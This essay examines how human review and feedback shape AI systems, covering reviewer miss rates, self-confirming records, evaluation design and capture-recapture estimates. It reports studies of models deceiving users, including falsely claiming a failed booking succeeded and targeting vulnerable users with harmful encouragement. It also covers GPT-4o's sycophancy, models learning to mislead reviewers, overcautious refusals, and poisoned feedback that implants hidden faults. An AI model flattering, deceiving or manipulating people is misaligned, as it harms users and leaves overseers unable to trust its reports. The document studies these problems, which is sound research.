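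Warning people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study, found that trying to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms made no significant difference.

### Checking an agent's work

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. In another study it cites, two systems differed by 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, but people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to reach the same reliability.

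In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

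In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants tested the agent's work beyond the required checks, but many of their tests could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In five tasks, participants produced output that showed the defect but did not recognise it.

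These defects were common, appearing in a third of the tasks. People may well miss a larger share of them when an agent is right 999 times out of 1,000.

Better displays do not necessarily help people notice more failures. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked an agent that operates a computer. They missed small but important errors in the record of its steps. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

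### How many flags are right

Even a careful reviewer produces mostly wrong flags if failures are rare enough. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary cases. A million cases include 100 failures, of which she flags 70, and 999,900 ordinary cases, of which she flags 9,999. The share of her flags that are right is

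70 / (70 + 9,999) ≈ 0.7 per cent

If a reviewer lowers her threshold to catch 91 of the failures, as in the earlier example, she also flags about 66,800 ordinary cases, and the share of flagged cases that are failures drops to 0.14 per cent.

If a reviewer flags 70 per cent of failures and 1 per cent of ordinary cases, the effect on a model trained on her flags depends on which ordinary cases she flags. If she flags them at random, the damage may be limited. A model with enough examples, and with features that separate failures from ordinary cases, learns these two rates, and a cut-off of 50 per cent would still separate the two groups.

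But people usually have a reason for flagging a case. Suppose 1.25 per cent of ordinary emails are honest invoices with new bank details, and the reviewer flags 80 per cent of these and no other ordinary emails. She still flags 1 per cent of ordinary emails overall. The model now learns a probability of 0.8 for the honest invoices and 0.7 for fraud, so it rates these invoices as more suspicious than fraud. Further rounds of such feedback can make the model even worse.

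A second check can make the flags much more accurate. If another reviewer with the same error rates independently checks the 10,069 flagged cases, she confirms 49 of the 70 failures and about 100 of the 9,999 false flags, so about 33 per cent of the confirmed flags are right. She reads only about 1 per cent of the original million cases, but the two reviewers together catch 49 failures, down from the 70 the first reviewer caught alone. If she instead reads all the cases and a flag from either reviewer is enough, they catch 91 failures, but only about 0.5 per cent of the flags are right.

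This calculation assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer also flags 80 per cent of the honest invoices with new bank details, she confirms about 8,000 of the false flags, and the share of flags that are correct stays at 0.6 per cent. In practice, when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, according to Chen and Howe. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading inconclusive. A different kind of check, such as phoning the supplier, would probably be more independent than a second look at the same email.

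### When reviewers do better

Reviewers who notice a failure are less likely to dismiss it on a machine's wrong advice if the failure is conspicuous. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recorded how many signs of cancer radiologists had noted before they saw an AI's output. The radiologists wrongly withdrew their suspicion in 33 of 346 readings when they had noted one sign, and in 11 of 223 when they had noted two. The researchers also say that wrong advice was more persuasive for subtle kinds of sign. Their counts don't clearly support this, because wrong reversals were about as common for distorted tissue, a subtle sign (10 of 202 readings), as for calcium deposits, a more obvious one (12 of 215).

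Participants in the programming study readily dealt with defects that made the automatic checks fail, but they didn't have to notice these defects themselves, because a comment explained the problem and they could not finish the task until the checks passed. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

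Some failures are noticeable only to someone using the product. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in one AI agent system that had 4,286 automatic tests. Most of the failures occurred while all the tests were passing, and the most productive way to find them was for a person to look at the product as a user would. The paper covers only failures that the tests missed, so it can't show that people are generally better than tests at finding failures.

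It is less clear whether people do better when a failure's consequences appear quickly. In a programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Practice could explain some of this. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback on every case makes people miss rare targets more often. When targets are rare, people learn from nearly all of this feedback that there was nothing to find, whereas participants in the programming study often learned that they had missed something. Neither study compared failures that do harm at once with failures whose harm appears weeks later, and direct evidence on this seems to be lacking.

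There is stronger evidence for choosing which cases people review. In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists working without AI read mammograms from a group in which half of the women had cancer, and found 81 per cent of the cancers. The original screeners, who saw mostly healthy women, had found 61 per cent of the same cancers. But the radiologists in the study correctly cleared 67 per cent of the healthy women, compared with 98 per cent in the original screening. They had no access to earlier mammograms or patient histories, which may have contributed to the false alarms.

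Selecting cases for review also makes the reviewer's flags more accurate. If a program picks cases so that one in 100 is a failure instead of one in 10,000, and her error rates stay the same, 41 per cent of her flags will be correct instead of 0.7 per cent. The gain will be smaller if she lowers her threshold because failures now seem common. She can also misjudge a well-chosen case, like the remote agent who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. And if the program picks cases by the model's uncertainty, she won't see errors the model made with high confidence.

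## How can corrections from people make a model worse?

If a model's outputs determine which cases people review, the resulting labels can make the model worse even when all of them are correct.

### Records that confirm themselves

Suppose a police force has one patrol and two districts with equal crime. Each day, software chooses which district to patrol, and the probability of choosing a district equals its share of the recorded crimes. Officers can record only the crimes they find in the district they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this process.

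At the start, each district has one recorded crime. The records change only on days when officers find a crime. If they find the first one in A, A has two of the three records, so the probability that they find the next crime there is 2/3. If they do, A has three of the four records and the probability rises to 3/4. After they find a third crime in A, the district has four of the five records and gets 80 per cent of the patrols.

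The probability that the first three crimes all come from the same district is 2/3 × 3/4, or one half, so a sequence like this is not unlikely. If the police tossed a coin each day to choose a district, the probability would be one quarter. Anyone who checked the records would find four crimes in A and one in B, which would seem to justify the patrols.

More data doesn't correct the mistake. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem to show that A's share settles at a random value. If each district starts with one record, every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If each starts with 100, the share usually settles between 43 and 57 per cent. But if A starts with 60 records and B with 40, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more often, A's share stays at 60 per cent on average.

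When crime rates differ, the share of patrols no longer settles at a random value. If a patrol finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols, though this can take a very long time. By a rough calculation, if both districts start with 100 records, A would still get about 30 per cent of the patrols when B had a million records. The shift was much faster in simulations of two districts of Oakland, California, where estimated drug use differed more. Allocating officers in proportion to drug use would have sent 57 per cent of them to one district, but within 1,000 days the model was sending all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the patrols go, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

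The remedy is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If A gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes that officers find in A and 10 per cent of those they find in B. If the two districts have equal crime, they then add records at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, this brought the model close to the right ratio. It also helped PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities have used, although its predictions still fluctuated a lot. The method assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate wherever they go, which may not hold for real police records.

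The same thing can happen outside policing. Ensign and colleagues mention hiring software, which gets feedback only on applicants whom the company hired. An accountant who reviews only the emails that a filter has blocked will likewise find only the kinds of fraud the filter already blocks.

### Training on approval

People who rate an answer often can't tell whether it is right, only whether it seems right or whether they like it. Training on their ratings makes well-liked answers more common, including flattering ones.

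On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

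Users' ratings can make a model favour flattery even if nobody means to reward it. In a made-up example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores 0.86 and the flattering one 0.66. If they count for 50 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. The flattering answer scores higher whenever ratings count for more than 40 per cent.

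The results of OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It added tests for flattery to its release process and said that it would in future block a release based on testers' impressions, even if the measurements looked good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

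Users may not correct such a model themselves. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on chatbots and mental health, summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering answers are common across leading models. These answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but they also increase people's trust in the model and their preference for it.

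Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the users couldn't see the failure. After training, the model often told them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and only 2 per cent of them were designed to reward the model for encouraging the harmful habit. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

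Average satisfaction hides this kind of harm. Suppose 98 out of 100 users like honest advice and two like encouragement. A model that gives everyone honest advice pleases 98 users, but one that can tell the groups apart can please all 100 by giving each group what it likes. The developer then sees satisfaction rise from 98 to 100 per cent. Standard tests for flattery and offensive language didn't reveal the change either.

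Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, it stopped the false claims, but the trained model began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but because all the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real users would give such ratings.

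### Can training make errors harder to spot?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people get worse at judging a model after it has trained on a reward that imitates human judgement. The models answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

Training barely improved correctness, but reviewers approved a much larger share of the wrong outputs. For stories, this share rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how reviewers check code. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote, and they were harder to read.

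*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) describes serious problems in the code for this experiment. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), but the code cut them to fewer than 500. In about 87 per cent of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

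Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with complete stories, a newer language model and some other changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers. The software had also cut about a third of the programming problem descriptions, but they are less sure how much that mattered.

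*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim and say that real reviewers don't have time to check long texts either. The experiment shows how training can go wrong when nobody who gives feedback has the information to recognise a wrong answer, though it doesn't seem to be good evidence about RLHF in general. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The best remedy may therefore be to give reviewers the sources, the tests and enough time to use them. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on users' ratings can produce models that mislead people, and Carroll had co-led the study with simulated users.

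### Reviewers who learn the model's bias

A reviewer can accept a model's wrong answer on a single case. After seeing many such answers, she can also start making the same mistake even when the model isn't involved.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65 per cent of new sets as "sad".

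The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were so unreliable, with only 63 per cent correct. If labels are unrelated to the faces but 53 per cent of them are "sad", a classifier can do no better than to answer "sad" every time, which matches 53 per cent of the labels. Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels of this kind, and it answered "sad" every time. When they used correct labels and switched only 3 per cent of them to "sad", the network's bias was 3 percentage points.

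Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets each. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers were "sad" 50 per cent of the time before the experiment and 61 per cent in its last part. A comparison group that saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. The effect came partly from the stronger bias in the network's answers and partly from the belief that the answers came from AI. When the researchers said that the network's answers were from a person, the figure reached only 55 per cent.

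Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's is a simple safeguard against automation bias. It prevents them from copying the model's answer in a particular case, but it did not stop the judgement of Glickman and Sharot's participants from shifting.

Accurate models can instead improve people's judgment. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots was going to the right. After working with an accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A program that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the researchers measured equally large effects from both. Glickman and Sharot suggest making people aware of such influence but have not tested whether that works.

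They also didn't retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so their experiments show each half of a loop in which people and models make each other more biased, but not how far the bias would grow over several rounds. The faces appeared only briefly, and a reviewer who can study a case or look up the answer may be harder to influence.

### Corrections that damage other behaviour

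A correction changes parameters that the model also uses for other cases. If training continues on the corrections alone, nothing in the data counteracts these side effects. The model can then lose an ability it used to have, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The email filter from the start can show both the damage and the usual remedy, which is to mix old data into the new. Its three features are an invoice, an attachment and an unknown sender. Suppose each has a weight of −0.69, and the accountant reports ten fraudulent emails in a row, all with an invoice and an attachment from a known sender. In a second version, the program follows each report with a training step on an old honest email, an invoice without an attachment from a new customer. With the same step size as before, 0.5, the filter gives these probabilities of fraud:

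| Email | Before | After ten fraud reports | After ten reports with old emails mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: invoice, attachment, known sender | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Honest: invoice, no attachment, unknown sender | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Honest: invoice, no attachment, known sender | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

If the filter is trained without old data, it learns to catch the fraud but also starts blocking honest invoices from new customers. Adding old data lets it deliver those invoices and still catch the fraud, though its predicted probability of fraud is slightly lower. This happens because training on honest emails partly reverses the increase in the weight for invoices and lowers the weight for unknown senders.

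The last row shows emails from known senders that mention an invoice but have no attachment. Their scores rise above the blocking threshold of 0.5 in both versions. The old data reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, because the mix contained no such emails.

Excessive refusal in chatbots has the same cause. If people reward a model for refusing to explain how to kill someone, and the training data contain no harmless requests with similar wording, the model may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Developers therefore need to add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Adding requests for recipes would do little to fix the problem, because they lack the features that the two requests about killing share.

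Mixing in the original data reduced the damage in Kaushik and colleagues' question-answering study, but this doesn't always work. Williams and colleagues added two existing collections of safety preferences to each round of training on user ratings. The model learned to encourage harmful habits even when these collections made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. It scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer could have thought the added data were working. Old data can stop a model from losing behaviour that the new feedback doesn't cover, but they are much less effective when the new feedback rewards the opposite behaviour in situations missing from the old data.

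### Careless and hostile feedback

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day, Tay was posting abusive messages. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

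Microsoft's chatbot Tay became the standard example of a system that learned bad behaviour from people, but how much it learned is unclear. According to PCWorld, Microsoft's Peter Lee didn't say how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to repeat their phrases and that Tay then added them to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase on command doesn't require learning, so some of the worst messages may have been just repetitions.

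Later research has studied people who deliberately give false labels or ratings to make a model worse, either in general or only in situations they choose. The second kind of attack is harder to detect because the model passes ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues point out that users could unintentionally cause such a hidden fault through their ratings, if the model learned to behave badly only with people like them.

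Most bad feedback is probably careless rather than hostile, and simple checks can catch some of it. On a fifth of the trials in one comparison group, Glickman and Sharot asked participants to report the answer they had just seen, and they excluded 14 people who got more than a tenth of these questions wrong. Hostile participants could easily pass such a test. Having a second person confirm each label, as in *Adversarial NLI*, works against both careless and hostile feedback if that person is honest and knows enough.

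### The effect of rarity

Corrupted feedback does much more damage when an event is rare. Suppose thieves use a few accounts they control to mark 20 fraudulent emails as honest. If the emails belong to a common type of fraud with 5,000 correct reports, the false reports make up 0.4 per cent of the labels and change very little. If the type is rare and the only correct reports are three from the accountant, 87 per cent of its labels are wrong, and a model that learns these proportions gives such an email a 13 per cent probability of being fraudulent.

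Two popular remedies, settling disagreements by majority vote and ignoring people who often disagree with others, would make this worse because the program would throw out the accountant's three reports. For rare events, it would be safer to send disagreements to an expert or check them against information outside the labels, for example by calling the supplier.

Honest but inconsistent labels cause a similar problem. Suppose reviewers recognise 40 per cent of the emails in a new type of fraud, and the model can't tell these emails apart. It learns to give each one a 0.4 probability of being fraud and, with a threshold of 0.5, delivers them all, including those like the ones the reviewers caught. In the same way, Glickman and Sharot's network learned from a small majority of "sad" labels to always answer "sad".

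Self-confirming records are also worse for rare events, because the remedy needs some data from the places the model neglects. Suppose a company checks a random 1 per cent of the emails delivered each month and counts each fraud it finds as 100. If a month's 100,000 emails include ten frauds, the sample will contain none of them about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate will be zero. If it contains one, the estimate will be 100, which is ten times too high. The estimates are right on average over many months, but any single month's estimate is of little use.

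Forgetting is also a bigger risk for rare kinds of case, since a random sample of old data will usually leave them out. A developer can avoid this by deliberately keeping examples of each known rare kind. This matters even after a model has mastered those cases, as the forgetful Pong agent showed.

Reviewers are less likely to adopt a model's bias about a single rare event. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw the network's answer 300 times, and the shift grew gradually. A neurologist who sees two CADASIL scans in her career has little chance to learn a model's mistakes about them, though seeing thousands of scans that the model labels normal might make her less likely to look for anything unusual.

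How well training on approval works depends more on whether people can check an answer than on how often the situation occurs. GPT-4o's flattery affected everyday conversations, where users had rated plenty of answers. Someone can check an unusual sum with a calculator, but someone who asks about an illness that few doctors have seen may have to judge the answer by how convincing it sounds.

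## How can anyone tell that a correction has worked?

Suppose the accountant has reported several invoices from stolen supplier accounts, and the company wants to know whether its email filter now blocks this kind of fraud. The usual check is a test set, a random sample of labelled emails that the developers keep out of training. If this fraud makes up one email in 10,000, a test set of 5,000 emails has a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it, in which case the score can't show whether the correction worked. If the test set contains one example, catching it raises the filter's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. A larger sample helps only if this fraud occurs where the developers collect their data.

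### Tests made of old mistakes

Testing the filter on the cases that people corrected exaggerates success. The old filter got every one of these cases wrong, so the new one can't do worse on them. If developers have also trained the new filter on these cases, it may simply have memorised them.

Suppose an old filter and a new one each miss 200 out of 1,000 frauds, and 100 of the frauds are missed by both. The new filter is no better overall, but on the 200 frauds that the old filter missed, it scores 50 per cent and the old one scores zero. That comparison leaves out the 100 frauds that the old filter caught and the new one missed.

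OpenAI's safety tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares these tests with a simulated deployment, in which a new model writes the next reply in a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the tests built from old failures correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. The simulated deployment was right 92 per cent of the time.

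This is OpenAI's evaluation of its own method. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur were no better overall than assuming that the rates wouldn't change. Old failures are still worth replaying to check that they haven't come back, but they are a poor guide to how often a new model will fail.

### The reported case, its neighbours and the kind

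If the filter blocks the exact email that the accountant reported, the correction has fixed that case. To see whether it has also fixed similar cases, she can change the amount, the supplier's name and some of the wording, then test the email again. To find out whether the filter has learned to recognize this kind of fraud, she needs examples that share little with the original except what makes it fraudulent, such as an email that is in another language, has no invoice, or asks the company to phone a new number.

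The last test can give a very different result from the first two. For example, Chen and colleagues' best method against hidden instructions worked well on one benchmark and hardly at all on another.

Someone has to decide which failures belong to the same kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not deal with it. If a company's fix is to phone every supplier whose bank details change, fraud through a stolen account and fraud through a forged letter are the same kind of failure. If the fix is a list of stolen accounts, fraud through each newly stolen account is a new kind. This definition is practical, but applying it requires testing what each fix catches.

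### Withholding whole kinds of event

To test whether feedback helps with missing events, researchers have to leave some known events out of the training data. They could sort known email frauds into twelve kinds, remove every example of three kinds, and not tell the people giving feedback which three. After training, they would test the filter on new examples of those three kinds, and on ordinary emails to detect false alarms and damage to other behaviour.

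Whether the kinds of event withheld from training may appear elsewhere in the experiment depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that active learning can find rare events, researchers should leave them, unlabelled, in the pool of examples that the system searches. They should remove the events from that pool too when testing whether people can supply them from memory. If the claim is that feedback carries over to events nobody has thought of, the participants must not know about these events, so researchers may have to invent one, such as a new kind of fraud. A language model's original training text may already include the withheld kind, so researchers also need the model's score on it before any feedback.

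One group of people should correct a copy of the model using the method under test, while another spends the same time labelling randomly chosen cases for a second copy. A third copy should get no feedback. Matching the groups by number of examples instead of time would favour slow methods. If a label takes 30 seconds and a new example takes four minutes to write, people who write 30 examples get eight times as much time as people who label 30.

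The group whose examples are chosen for labelling at random is essential because a selection rule may add little. In *Towards Understanding the Behaviors of Optimal Deep Active Learning Algorithms* (2021), the best existing rules improved on random order by only 1.49 per cent on average across three image and language tasks. The best order the researchers found by searching gained 7.53 per cent, so there was room for better rules.

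The test also needs enough cases. With 100 examples of a withheld kind, a miss rate of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Three withheld kinds provide only three observations of how feedback carries over to a new kind, however many examples there are of each. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment, withholding other kinds.

Some of the experiments described earlier come close to parts of this design:

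| Experiment | What the researchers withheld | Comparison | Source of the feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman and colleagues, rare images | 450 concepts, from the network's earlier training | Random labelling, same number of labels | Stored labels | Average precision of 0.695 with uncertainty sampling and 0.436 with random labels |
| Kaushik and colleagues, question writing | No kind of question, but tests came from 12 other collections | Ordinary questions, same number | 741 people | BERT did better after ordinary questions on 9 of the 12 |
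| Chen and colleagues, failures of language models | One benchmark for each of ten failures | The model without the correction | Benchmark scores | The best method helped on all ten hidden benchmarks |

A study that withheld whole kinds of examples and randomly assigned people to methods would test the claim about missing events much more directly. Coleman and colleagues did only the first in this experiment, which didn't use people, and Kaushik and colleagues did only the second.

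### Simulated annotators and real people

Coleman and colleagues used simulated annotators. With real ones, they would have had to pay for 900,000 labels for every method they tested. In most simulations of this kind, researchers take a data set that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one when the learner requests it.

Unlike a person, this simulated annotator never gets tired, overlooks a rare case or accepts the model's wrong answer. It may also suit the learner better than a person would. *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017) compared a human with a program, each answering ten queries on each of three image tasks. The learner scored 0.3 to 0.6 points higher with the program in all six comparisons, on a scale up to 10, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers suspect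 the scores were higher because the program was the same type of classifier as the learner.

Simulations can also make interactive learning look worse than it is. Margatina and Aletras (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that results on existing labelled data may be a lower bound on how well active learning works on real data. A simulated annotator has only the stored labels, so it can't mention a fraud it heard about from a colleague or suggest splitting a category in two. Researchers can therefore hide a known event from the learner, but they can't include one that the original annotators failed to recognise.

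Experiments with real people avoid these problems but tend to be small. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 19 papers and found ten with user studies. In one, three people searched for five video clips and did better with the interactive version of the search system. In another, 12 people built contact groups. Choosing contacts by hand worked well for small groups, while ReGroup, which suggests members, worked better for large and varied ones. Most of the 19 papers evaluated only one aspect of their system.

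These experiments are hard to repeat because the person and the system both change. Two people who start with the same model may correct different errors, which leaves them with different models. In a study by Boukhelifa and colleagues, experts explored their own data with their own questions, so other researchers could repeat the procedure but not the discoveries. Missing events add another difficulty, since a participant who has seen the withheld fraud can't take part again as if she hadn't. Each method therefore needs new participants, and differences between people can easily hide a modest difference between methods.

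### Estimating how many kinds remain

Withholding known kinds doesn't show how many unknown ones exist. Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, can provide an estimate. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later make a second catch. The share of tagged animals in the second catch indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and n₁₂ in both, the estimated population is

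N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that capture-recapture assumes every animal is equally likely to be caught. Researchers introduced the method to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

Suppose two reviewers test a chatbot independently. The first finds 20 kinds of failure and the second finds 15, 10 of which the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20, so she probably finds about half of all kinds. If her 15 are half of the total, there are 30. Together the reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, which leaves an estimated five that neither has found.

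The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same things. If there are ten more kinds that neither would recognise, the counts and the estimate stay the same, but the true number is 40. The estimate is also too low if both reviewers find the same kinds harder to notice. Suppose half of the 40 kinds are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. On average, each finds 18 kinds, 13 of which the other also finds, so the estimate is about 25. Together they have seen 23, so the estimate implies that about two remain, when there are actually 17.

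Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software inspections don't fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. They propose correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

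*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, a report on the same study, recommends a jackknife estimate for four or more inspectors, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The simplest jackknife multiplies the number of defects that only one of k inspectors found by (k − 1)/k, and adds the result to the total found. If four inspectors find 25 defects, including 8 that were each found by just one inspector, the estimate is 25 + 8 × 3/4 = 31. But a defect that no inspector could recognise still doesn't affect the estimate.

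### The chance of meeting a new failure

Counting failures gives the same weight to one that affects every user as to one that affects hardly anyone. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that developers need the probability that a user will meet an undiscovered defect. They apply Good–Turing estimation to users' defect reports and call the result an upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 50 reports was at least as high as the true probability in 57 per cent of samples.

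The estimate also applies only to the version that people tested. If a program crashes at login for everyone, all the reports concern the same defect. No defect has just one report, so the estimate is zero. Once developers fix the crash, users can run into defects in the rest of the program for the first time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the estimate as a snapshot, so developers need new reports after the fix.

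Developers who keep checking an estimate and stop testing when it looks low enough may stop when it is low only by chance. Li and colleagues designed an upper limit that remains valid however often developers check it. It works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below, say, 10 per cent. In a simple version, a gambler starts with $1. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies her money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55.

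Suppose a bettor starts with $1, and her money grows by 5 per cent after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks by 45 per cent after each session with one. If the chance of a new kind is exactly 10 per cent per session, she breaks even on average, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If the chance is higher, she loses money on average. So if the chance is 10 per cent or more, the probability that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5 per cent, and developers can stop testing when she reaches it. This takes 62 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, and she needs about 12 more to make up for each new kind.

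The full method combines bets of different sizes and starting times. When tested on records of coding agents that contained 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind was below 10 per cent, because new kinds kept turning up. The limit held throughout the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3 per cent of trials. A language model had identified the failures, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work with human reviewers. Li and colleagues also point out that their limit ignores how much harm a failure does.

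### Forecasting from the most extreme outputs

A known kind of failure can be too rare to occur in testing but still occur in use. Because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the probability that the answer shows a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. Researchers can estimate it by generating many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model.

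The team converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such requests are. The points tend to form a straight line, so the team fits one to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here a third, with every tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is then about 0.2 per cent for the most dangerous request in 10,000 and about 1.7 per cent for the most dangerous in 100,000. Someone who repeated that last request would get the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

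The team tested its forecasts on Claude models from 2024. When it used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the main test of requests about dangerous substances, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The team's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

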